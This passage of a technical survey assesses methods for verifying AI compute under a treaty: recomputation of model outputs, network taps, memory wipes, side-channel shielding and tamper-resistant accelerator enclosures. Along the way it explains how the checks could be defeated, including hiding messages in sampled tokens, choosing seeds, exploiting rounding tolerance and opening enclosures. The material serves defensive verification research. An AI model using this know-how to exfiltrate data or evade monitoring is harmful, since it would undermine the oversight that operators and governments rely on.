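*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the same idea to everything that leaves a cluster. The prover must show that a randomly selected output is well predicted by a permitted computation on the recorded inputs. If that computation gives a token a probability of p, about −log₂ p bits remain unexplained, which is one bit when p is 50% and about 0.0145 bits when p is 99%.

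The paper describes three ways to do this without exposing secrets. The prover could recompute inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could recompute inside one that the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. So far this is a design with a plan for a prototype. The experiments by Rinberg and colleagues come closest to testing the design's central idea.

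### Reproducing every bit

If the verifier could reproduce the prover's rounding exactly, there would be no approximate matches to exploit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this is often possible, because most of the apparent randomness comes from details of the setup that the prover can record:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
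- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the versions of the software
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Cankaya ran Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary inference software, and repeated runs matched bit for bit. Different cards of the same type also gave identical results. Results varied only for some models with weights compressed to integers, because the software let the chip add numbers in whatever order they arrived.

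The verifier may not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values compared in one attention block, and it also reproduced a full pass through the model on an A100. The program failed on some very short inputs on the H100. With 100 tokens, about 38% of the values from one operation were wrong because Nvidia's library had switched to a proprietary routine that the program didn't model.

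This kind of imitation is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample. Checking 3,200 requests a day, each of 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors by raw arithmetic. Cankaya expects at least ten times as many to be needed, but even a few dozen processors would be a trivial expense for a large data centre.

Exact matching can expose an undeclared request in a batch only if the extra request changes the rounding. Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the results when models were processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra request would not change the output. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding depends on the properties that verifiers care about.

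The seed is another weak point. A prover that chooses the seeds could generate many honest answers to the same prompt and send the one that happens to encode its message, and every bit would still match on recomputation. To prevent this, the parties would need to generate the seeds jointly or let the verifier choose them.

### How many records to check

The formula for spot checks on chips also works for records of computing. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

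P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. A 95% chance requires n to be about 3/f, so finding cheating that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many checks.

The most important assumption is that the record is complete, because checking recorded jobs cannot reveal a secret job that was never recorded. Rinberg and colleagues assume a trusted log of every input and output, which is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers from a thief. Under a treaty, the owner of the servers is the suspect, so the log would have to come from equipment such as the network taps designed by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

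The sample also has to be unpredictable, or the prover could falsify only the records that the verifier won't check.

The formula also assumes that every false record fails the check and every honest one passes. If the check exposes only one false record in ten, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 26%. False alarms may be a bigger problem. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an audit of 3,000 records would flag about 30 honest ones, along with at most about three false ones. The verifier could hardly accuse a state of cheating on that evidence. The best argument for exact reproduction is that it should produce very few false alarms if the prover has recorded its setup correctly.

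Finally, the records have to be of similar size. If one record covers a single answer and another covers a month of training, a cheat may need to falsify only one record in a million. The verifier can correct for this by sampling records in proportion to the computing each represents. With that correction, falsifying 0.1% of the work on a 100,000-chip cluster would misreport only about 100 chips' worth, far below what Baker and colleagues call large-scale.

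### Training

None of these experiments covers training. Training includes a "backward pass", which works out how to adjust the weights, and the chips must then combine their adjustments. Both steps create more opportunities for the order of additions to vary. Cankaya notes that some widely used backward-pass software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although fixed-order alternatives exist and the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses them.

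Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training exactly repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The performance loss is much larger with tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer across chips, where the repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%. Exact repetition may not always be necessary. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

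A verifier could rerun a few steps of training if the prover had saved the weights from just before them. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy for each of 100 steps would take about 81 terabytes. A large cluster can easily store that much, but to make every step of a long run available, the prover would have to store far more or regenerate the missing weights from occasional saved copies.

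Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to give a trusted machine access to weights and code. Their main problem is that they take a long time to compute. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter language model. A frontier training run can involve millions of steps on a much larger model.

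*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving something less ambitious. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score the model gets. For the main operations, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second. This could support a rule that models must pass agreed tests, but not a limit on the size of training runs, because the proof contains no information about how the developer trained the model.

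Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the training itself. In their blueprint, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure. Taps record the traffic between machines while the chips hash intermediate results, and the auditor then demands proofs for randomly chosen values. With 4,605 samples, the auditor would almost certainly detect errors in 1% of the values, but by the same formula would have only a 37% chance of detecting errors in 0.01% of them.

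The blueprint estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training. It lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which it says nobody has demonstrated. VeriLoRA has proved backward passes on larger models, but in a simplified arithmetic, so the claim presumably applies only to the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. The blueprint also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Both are common in frontier AI, so 36 months looks optimistic for a tool that could verify a typical frontier run.

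### The readiness these results support

The table gives the highest NASA level that each result seems to justify for use against a host who may cheat. Ansari put recomputation as a whole at level 2 or 3. The tests of TOPLOC and Token-DiFR support level 4 for inference, because the complete procedure worked on real chips in a laboratory. None of the results reaches level 5, which requires a realistic trial with a host trying to cheat.

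| Method | Largest model tested | Level | Main untested or unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 70 billion parameters | 4, for detecting a substituted model | Text that the declared model didn't write |
| Token-DiFR | 30 billion | 4 | Speculative decoding and a wider range of attacks |
| Limit on leaked information | 30 billion | 3 | Prompts chosen to create near-ties |
| Bit-exact reruns on matching chips | GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model | 4 | Cheating by the operator |
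| Bit-exact imitation on other processors | 4 billion | 3 | Mixture-of-experts models and chips not made by Nvidia |
| Bounding unexplained information | None | 2 | A working prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | 13 billion, for one fine-tuning step | 3 | A full training run in the chips' own arithmetic |

The lack of tests at frontier scale may be the easiest remaining gap to close for inference, since bit-exact reruns already work on some large models. But outsiders can't test the leading American models without access to their weights, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to run the tests themselves or let a trusted team do it.

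Recomputation is harder when a data centre uses mixed hardware. A Chinese data centre might use both Nvidia and domestic chips, and engineers would have to work out how each domestic chip rounds numbers before they could imitate it. Other researchers have done this for some AMD chips, which suggests the method isn't limited to Nvidia. However, Chinese manufacturers would probably need to cooperate.

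## Engineering tests of network taps and memory wipes

The network taps that supply the records for recomputation would need support from memory wipes, which would clear any data or model the prover hadn't declared, and from shielding, which would stop information from leaving except through the tapped cables. Engineers have begun to test taps and wipes on real hardware, but most of the published figures, including nearly all the costs, are still calculations. The few bench tests measured speed when no one was cheating and did not test whether the equipment could resist a prover who cheats.

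### How a tap records traffic without revealing it

The longer cables in a data centre are optical fibres, which carry data as pulses of light. The simplest way to copy the data is with a splitter, which joins the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light passes into the second one. A splitter contains no electronics or software, so inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope.

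The copied light goes to the verifier's hash processor, which hashes each group of data packets. The hashes commit the prover to its record without the verifier having to read it.

A hash of a very short text would be less private, because a verifier could hash every likely text and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. To make this search impractical, they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

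The hash processor belongs to the verifier but handles the prover's secrets, so the prover checks its output by recomputing the hashes. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the hashes also pass through a prover-owned device that sends them on at a controlled pace, so that their timing can't carry a message. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

Some labels on the packets have to be random to keep the connections secure. The design overwrites these with numbers that the two parties generate together. Each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither party can choose the result. Both can then check that the device used the right number, and the system doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

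### Traffic leaving the data centre

The frontend network is much easier to tap than the backend network, because a language model's answers are tiny compared with the data that chips exchange to produce them.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which Cankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates the external traffic from figures that DeepSeek published about its own servers. At those rates, a unit of 256 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation would write about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in a wrapper of formatting that brings it to about 250 bytes, so the unit would send

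385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second,

or 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). An inexpensive network card could handle that. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gb/s.

The cost estimate multiplies this traffic by 100 to allow for everything else that might cross the boundary. The taps would then need about 150 FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to the cost.

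That figure covers only parts, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to make sure that every cable has a tap. The factor of 100 is also a guess, because Cankaya had no data on normal traffic into and out of an AI data centre. But even if the traffic were a hundred times greater than assumed, the parts would still cost only about 1% as much as the data centre.

Cankaya and colleagues calculated the throughput and storage for a cluster of 100,000 chips. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second and 200 bytes per token, the cluster would send 40 gigabytes a second, or 320 Gb/s. A year of hashes would take up 200 petabytes, and the prover's copy of the traffic another 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the prover's copy would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume a separate packet and hash for every token.

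The calculation assumes that most of the traffic is answers from language models to outside customers. The design also depends on physical security to close every route except the tapped cables, and on recomputation to check the answers.

The paper estimates that if the recomputation has to tolerate rounding differences, the answers from a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could still carry about 40 megabits of hidden information per second. Bit-exact recomputation could bring this close to zero. Better taps would not help, because the tap would record the traffic correctly in either case.

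The only part that Cankaya and colleagues report running is a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic they calculated. Other researchers have built devices that clean up packet labels at 100 gigabits a second, so the speed is probably achievable, but those devices were for settings in which one party could trust the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a hardware demonstration in a few months.

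### Hashing a live link

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* provides the best measurements so far. Amodo's engineers sent traffic over a 400 Gb/s link to a server with an ordinary 32-core processor, which tried to hash every packet as it arrived.

The results depended on packet size. At 9,000 bytes, which is common for bulk transfers in AI data centres, all the algorithms kept up. At 1,500 bytes, all but BLAKE3 did. At 512 bytes and below, none did. Small packets are harder to keep up with because a full link carries more of them, up to 595 million a second. At the smallest size, 64 bytes, even the machine generating the traffic couldn't fill the link.

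Amodo Design treats packets of 1,500 bytes and above as realistic, which seems right for traffic inside a data centre, but streamed answers may use smaller ones. The fingerprinting paper assumes about 200 bytes per token, with each token in its own packet, and the server fell behind at packet sizes both above and below that. Putting ten tokens in each message, as the paper recommends for privacy, would cut the number of packets to a tenth and might let the server keep up.

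The choice of algorithm may be harder to settle. The two fastest, SipHash and AES-GMAC, depend on a secret key. Amodo Design points out that this could be useful if only the verifier had the key, because a valid hash could then come only from the verifier's hardware. But in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover has to recompute the hashes, so it would need the key too, and these algorithms aren't meant to withstand somebody who knows the key. BLAKE3 needs no secret key, but it kept up only with the largest packets.

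An FPGA running SHA-3, another algorithm without a secret key, could be fast enough. In theory, twelve hashing circuits would handle 410 Gb/s using about 13% of a $4,000 FPGA, but Amodo had not yet tested one. It did test Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors that is much more compact than a server. The card's encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 Gb/s, well short of the target. Amodo doubts that a full server on every link would be acceptable where verifiers must cover 10,000 or more links, so FPGAs or custom chips will probably be necessary inside the data centre.

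Another difficulty is that ordinary networking software may divide the same answer into packets differently each time, as *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* notes. A different division produces different hashes, so the prover must either store the traffic exactly as it was or use software that always divides it the same way. Amodo Design considers what exactly to hash, and how to reproduce it, the most important open question.

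### Traffic between chips

The links connecting one 256-chip unit to other units can carry about 204,800 Gb/s, more than 250,000 times the estimated external traffic. That is too much to store, so *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes sampling. Engineers would put a splitter on every link, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the hash processor.

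Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 Gb/s of data, which one FPGA could probably handle. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. Small samples are still informative because the numbers that chips exchange during training are practically unique to the calculation that produced them. The verifier can rerun the declared step and check whether the numbers match.

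All of this is calculated, and light loss could prevent it from working in practice. A splitter reduces the light reaching the machine at the far end of the cable. If a fraction x of the light continues, the loss in decibels is −10 log₁₀ x, or about 0.5 when the splitter diverts 10%. On paper, the fibre that usually connects units can tolerate this loss, but the cheaper short-range fibre often found inside a unit generally can't. Meta's measurements of its own data centres show that some working links receive much less light than others. Cankaya expects that even a half-decibel loss would noticeably increase the failure rate across a large fleet.

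Many of the shortest links are copper, and optical splitters don't work on copper. Tapping these links would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips, and manufacturing couldn't start for at least a year. Nvidia's racks already connect 72 chips by copper, and a 576-chip version is planned, so optical taps will miss a growing share of the traffic between chips.

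The supply of optical switches is another constraint. At one switch per 256 chips, a world stock equivalent to 100 million H100s would need about 390,000 switches, but manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. The note suggests starting with external taps, adding taps on the storage network over the following months or year, and phasing in the rest over several years. A treaty that began with inference only, as *Plan A* recommends, could postpone most of the last stage by removing the backend cables.

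### Memory wipes

A tap records what passes along a cable, but a server may already contain a model or data that the verifier doesn't know about. In a memory wipe, the prover fills the server's memory with other data and proves that it has done so:

1. The verifier sends a random starting number. The server uses it to calculate a very long series of values and writes them to every available location.
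2. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline for each reply.
3. If the replies are correct and on time, the values must have been in memory, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

The verifier could send all the values itself, but filling the roughly 500 terabytes in a rack over a 400 Gb/s link would take two to three hours.

The method only works if the server can't save space by calculating values when the verifier asks for them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* uses a published scheme in which each value is a hash of earlier ones:

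L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)).

Here L(n) is the value for location n, H is the hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are the entries on which n depends. Recalculating a missing value takes at least γ hashes. The wipe is secure if q, the number of hashes the server can calculate before the deadline, is less than γ. Amodo's test processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second, so with a deadline of one millisecond, q was 40,900, below the 65,536 that Amodo set for γ. In a real inspection, the verifier would have to calculate q for the fastest hardware that might be in the building, which could require a larger γ and a slower wipe.

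This protection takes a lot of computing, because the server has to calculate many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single block would take about 61 hours and 9.1 trillion hashes, over 2,000 times the number of values stored. Dividing the memory into many smaller blocks makes filling it far quicker. Amodo corrected the first wipe times it published because they didn't account for part of the security requirement.

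Amodo carried out the actual wipe on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, overwriting more than 1,900 of its roughly 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. On a server with Nvidia H200 chips, the engineers measured how quickly the processors could generate the values used to overwrite memory. From those speeds, they calculated that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, one of the servers in Nvidia's newer racks, would take about 43 minutes.

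Disks are much slower. The test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 mebibytes a second over a full terabyte. At that speed, wiping the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take roughly a day, although writing to several drives at once might help. A weekly 43-minute wipe would put the server out of use for 0.4% of the time, while a weekly 24-hour wipe would put it out of use for 14%. Keeping the disks outside the servers might avoid most of the delay, and Amodo Design plans to look into it.

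Some memory has to hold the operating system and drivers during the wipe. Amodo hopes to keep this below one gibibyte, which is enough for a small model but far too little for a frontier one. Connected machines also have to be wiped together or disconnected from one another, because a one-millisecond deadline is too long to show which machine answered. A shorter deadline might identify the machine, but Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Amodo has not yet worked out how long the questions would take.

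### Side-channel shielding

Information can leave a computer through side channels, such as radio waves, sound or small changes in the power supply. Taps and wipes would be much less useful for verification if a prover could communicate freely with its servers through these channels.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) sets a limit of a few kilobits per second on side channels instead of trying to block them completely. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters out of the data center would take more than three years. The limit would also make it impractical to coordinate ordinary training across separate machines. A short research result could still leak, as it could through a model's answers.

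The physics is well understood. The most information that a channel can carry per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Enclosures and filters reduce S, and jamming raises N. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second, the signal would have to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures block radio signals far more strongly than that, but AI racks need openings for air, power and optical cables, which make shielding harder.

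The equipment would cost roughly 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the racks it protected. That estimate excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. MIRI bases its confidence in the approach on three weeks of reading the research literature. Nobody has built the proposed combination of defences, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on it.

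### The next demonstrations

None of the results in the table comes from a test on a full rack.

| Component | Best evidence so far | Next demonstration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing external traffic | Bench test on a 400 Gb/s link | An FPGA that hashes small packets at full speed with an unkeyed algorithm |
| Complete tap without a jointly trusted processor | Calculation and a slow software simulation | A hardware version connected to one inference server, followed by a red-team trial |
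| Optical sampling between units | Calculation | Splitters on working links, with measured failure rates |
| Taps on copper links | Calculation | A prototype built with a switch or chip manufacturer |
| Wiping working memory | Bench test on a Raspberry Pi, with speeds measured on an H200 server | A complete, timed wipe of an AI server, including the verifier's questions |
| Wiping disks | Bench test on single drives | Simultaneous wipes of all the drives in a server |
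| Side-channel shielding | Calculation from published research | A shielded rack in normal operation, followed by a red-team trial |

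## Tamper-resistant enclosures for accelerator boards

Tamper-resistant enclosures are meant to prevent physical tampering with the hardware inside, or at least to reveal it. They matter most for accelerators, the boards that carry an AI chip and its memory, when the chip is supposed to report on its own work. An attacker who extracts the chip's signing key can sign false reports, and one who rewires its circuits can bypass its rules.

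The tiny size of the circuits gives only limited protection. A focused ion beam can cut and rewire a finished chip, and renting one costs about a hundred dollars an hour, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Under a treaty, the suspected cheater also owns the building, can practise on spare boards, and has all the time between inspections to work.

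*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes several kinds of protection:

- A tamper-resistant design makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not for all of them.
- A tamper-evident design doesn't stop an attack, but it lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that one has happened.
- A tamper-responding design detects an attack and acts, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip.

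One product can both resist tampering and reveal it. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small security module in which epoxy covers the electronics to resist attack, and a seal on the outer case shows whether anybody has opened it.

How much protection an enclosure needs depends on whether the treaty checks past work or makes guarantees about future work. *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says tamper evidence is enough for checking past work, as long as nobody could open many enclosures unnoticed. Guarantees about future work require more, because a state that is leaving the treaty won't care who sees the broken seals. The enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before the owner could remove the rules restricting its use.

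### What banks and broadcasters learned

Banks have for decades used hardware security modules, the sealed computers that hold the keys for checking customers' PINs. Chip designers also use the term for a protected area within a chip, which is generally weaker. In Anderson's account, the early modules had switches that cut the power to the key memory when somebody opened the lid. Attackers could cut through the case instead, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors. A maintenance engineer could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

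By about 2000, the better manufacturers had separated the batteries and other serviceable parts from the core and set the core in solid epoxy. A patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away, so manufacturers added a sensor mesh to the most expensive products. The mesh in IBM's 4758 had four overlapping zig-zag conductors in a plastic sheet, surrounded by a chemically similar material that made them hard to find. Cutting into the mesh would break a conductor and erase the keys.

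The 4758 was the first commercial product certified at the top level of the US government's FIPS standard. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it and never found a way through the hardware. They did find sequences of permitted commands that made the banking software leak PINs or keys. Software can therefore leak secrets even if the enclosure around it is never breached.

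Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS rating, Level 4, in April 2025, from IBM and the company Private Machines. The closest to an AI accelerator is probably Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes it as the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4, under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The certificate shows that a tamper-responding enclosure can be large enough for a server.

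Nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, but Petrie and Aarne note that little is public about how the devices' defences work. Secrecy is common in this industry because physical defences are easier to defeat once an attacker understands them. This secrecy suits a bank but would suit a treaty badly, because the second government would want to examine the design before letting the devices into its own data centres or relying on them in its rival's.

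Banks also want their security modules to stay shut, whereas satellite television companies had to send decoding cards to customers who might want to copy them, which is closer to the problem of verifying a treaty. Pirates began by intercepting messages to the cards, then probed the chips, and by the late 1990s some were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct the circuits. The cards often shared one secret key, so breaking a single card let pirates make many forgeries.

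A treaty body could avoid that mistake by giving every accelerator its own key. But it could not copy the broadcasters' remedy of replacing the cards quickly and cheaply, because replacing 200,000 accelerators whenever somebody discovered a new attack would cost billions of dollars.

### From a bank module to a 1,200-watt chip

The biggest engineering difference is heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of it has to cross the enclosure. If the wall sits between the chip and its cooler, the temperature difference across the wall is

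ΔT = qL / k,

where q is the heat flowing through each square metre, L the thickness of the wall and k how well the material conducts heat. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, an early account of the FlexHEG guard processor, did this sum for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres behind two centimetres of copper. The chip would be 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall, or 62°C if the outside stayed at 20°C.

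Plain copper keeps the chip at an acceptable temperature but can't detect a drill. Sensor meshes can, but they are usually backed with ordinary plastics, which conduct heat roughly two thousand times less well than copper. By the same formula, a plastic layer only a tenth of a millimetre thick, placed directly over the chip, would raise its temperature by more than 400°C, so an enclosure designed like the 4758's would destroy the chip.

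The sensing layer could instead go outside the cooler, but then the coolant has to pass through it. For air-cooled boards, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with a radio sensor that detects changes in the foam's shape. The prototype they cite for radio sensing had been tested only against metal probes. Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips, need liquid cooling. Their coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

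Data must also pass in and out of the enclosure. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and if each chip has its own enclosure, the owner could read or alter that traffic between enclosures. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting it would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

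The need for repairs is a reason to keep enclosures small. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's record of training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, a chip in its own enclosure would fail about once in six years, whereas a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about once a month. If every failure were permanent and nobody could open the rack, about 40% of its chips would have failed after three years. Some failures need only a restart, so the real loss would be smaller.

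Large enclosures have advantages as well. They are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, and they keep the busiest connections inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips to replace any that fail, which is easier in Nvidia's racks than in Google's, where the chips form a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. But an attacker who gets into a large enclosure reaches every chip in it.

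Anderson estimated that there were tens of thousands of hardware security modules worldwide, fewer than the chips in one of the largest AI data centres. A bank can treat a false alarm as a nuisance, but false alarms would be routine in a data centre that large. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in a hundred years, 200,000 enclosures would give about 2,000 a year, or five or six a day. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the chips lost would cost $60 million a year.

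In Anderson's experience, temperature changes are the worst cause of false alarms. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and some of the modules his group bought online had erased themselves before they arrived. An accelerator also heats and cools as its workload changes. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes the difficulty of making sensors that tolerate normal environmental changes but still react to a small hole.

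Older meshes also need continuous power, so every enclosure would need a battery in or beside it. Newer ones use a physical unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in the mesh. Drilling through the mesh changes those differences, so the device can no longer produce its key. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) points out that such a device stays protected even when completely switched off.

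A PUF is less useful for stopping an owner from running the chip. Recreating the key may take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The chip would also have to depend on something that only the key can unlock, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unlocked copy, the owner could load it onto every chip.

### FlexHEG and TamperSec

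FlexHEG seals the AI chip, its memory and the guard processor into one enclosure. The guard processor controls what enters and leaves, signs statements about the work, and can block the chip from running. It accepts new rules only if an agreed number of governments or other parties have signed them. It could also require a new authorisation every three months, so that an owner couldn't ignore an update.

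The design has become less drastic over time. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wanted any attempt at tampering to erase the secrets and permanently disable the chip. By June 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* had made permanent disablement optional. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap begins with a tamper-evident enclosure that engineers could fit to existing data centres.

The change makes the proposal easier to accept. A state would be reluctant to install chips that can destroy themselves, since a rival who learned to trigger the self-destruction remotely could disable a whole fleet. Petrie and colleagues had already listed resistance to that kind of sabotage among their design constraints. However, a FlexHEG that is only tamper-evident can't enforce a state's commitments after the state decides to leave the agreement.

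Disabling a chip reliably is also difficult. Petrie and Aarne consider spreading one-time switches through the circuits, which requires a new chip design, or applying a damaging voltage, which could be retrofitted. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports that some graphics chips survived attempts to destroy them physically.

FlexHEG's developers have become more pessimistic about whether enclosures can withstand attacks by states. In 2024 they wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably can and that the cost per device is hard to estimate, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 judgement was based on a new test.

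Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, and said the device wasn't intended to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. This work can show whether a guard processor gets useful data, but it provides little evidence on whether a closed enclosure could cool a data centre chip or survive an attack.

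The other main effort is TamperSec, a company whose work on accelerator enclosures Cankaya and colleagues cite (as Happel, 2026). Happel's recruitment notice, posted under the name jonathan h, describes a product that would prevent nanometre-scale modifications and so stop an owner from disabling on-chip rules. The company was looking for an engineer to design and prototype sensor layers, which suggests that this central component was still in development. The notice is good evidence of what TamperSec is trying to build, but not of how well it works.

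Independent assessments were cautious too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reported that nobody had extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on the powerful chips used for AI training, and suggested starting with FPGAs if chip designers wouldn't cooperate.

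Some of the engineering may be done without a treaty, because AI companies want to prevent theft of their models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rack enclosures around systems that process protected models, inside specially constructed rooms with controlled entrances. Working on such racks would give engineers practice with cooling and maintenance. However, the racks are designed for owners who want the protection to work, and a treaty would need enclosures that work even if the owner doesn't want them to.

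### A milestone for an enclosure

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with results within one to three years of April 2025. They ask for a recommended design and evidence that it is secure and not too disruptive, ideally from a red-team trial. This is a sensible project description, but two governments would also need specific criteria for deciding whether a design passes.

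The pass mark for detection can be lower than one might think. Suppose that a state has opened a fraction q of its enclosures and closed them again, and that an inspector who examines an opened one recognises it with probability d. With n random checks, the spot-check formula for missing chips becomes

1 − (1 − qd)^n.

If the state has opened 1% of the enclosures and inspectors recognise tampering in half of the opened ones they examine, checking 600 enclosures gives a 95% chance of detecting the tampering. This supports Petrie and Aarne's view that even imperfect seals would make large-scale tampering risky. The calculation assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are random. If the state finds a method that leaves no visible trace, inspectors will recognise none of the opened enclosures, and checking more won't help.

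The pass marks below apply to a tamper-evident enclosure around a single accelerator. The figures for heat and data come from current chips, and the others are reasonable starting points for negotiation.

| Requirement | Possible pass mark | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1,200 watts continuously, without slowing the chip | A calculation for a 700-watt chip behind copper |
| Data | 900 gigabytes a second, encrypted | An estimate that encryption would use about 3% of the chip's computing power |
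| False alarms | At most one a year per 100 enclosures | Experience with bank modules, which produce much less heat |
| Repairs | Technicians can replace a failed board without an unobserved gap | Maintenance procedures for bank modules |
| Added cost | At most 5% | Petrie and Aarne's guess at what companies would tolerate to satisfy regulators |
| Detection | Inspectors recognise at least half of the enclosures that skilled attackers have opened and closed | FIPS certification of other devices, and reports that some Cold War seals can be beaten |

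The security modules that banks use to protect PINs are at level 9 on NASA's readiness scale. For an accelerator whose owner may cheat, the evidence supports only level 2 or 3, since most of it consists of calculations and experience with other equipment. Running an accelerator at full power for several months inside a closed enclosure, while it exchanges encrypted data with its neighbours at full speed, would settle the first two rows of the table. The experiment would be fairly cheap and wouldn't need an attacker. Testing the false-alarm rate would take a much larger trial, because about 300 enclosures would have to run for a year without an alarm to give 95% confidence that the rate is low enough.

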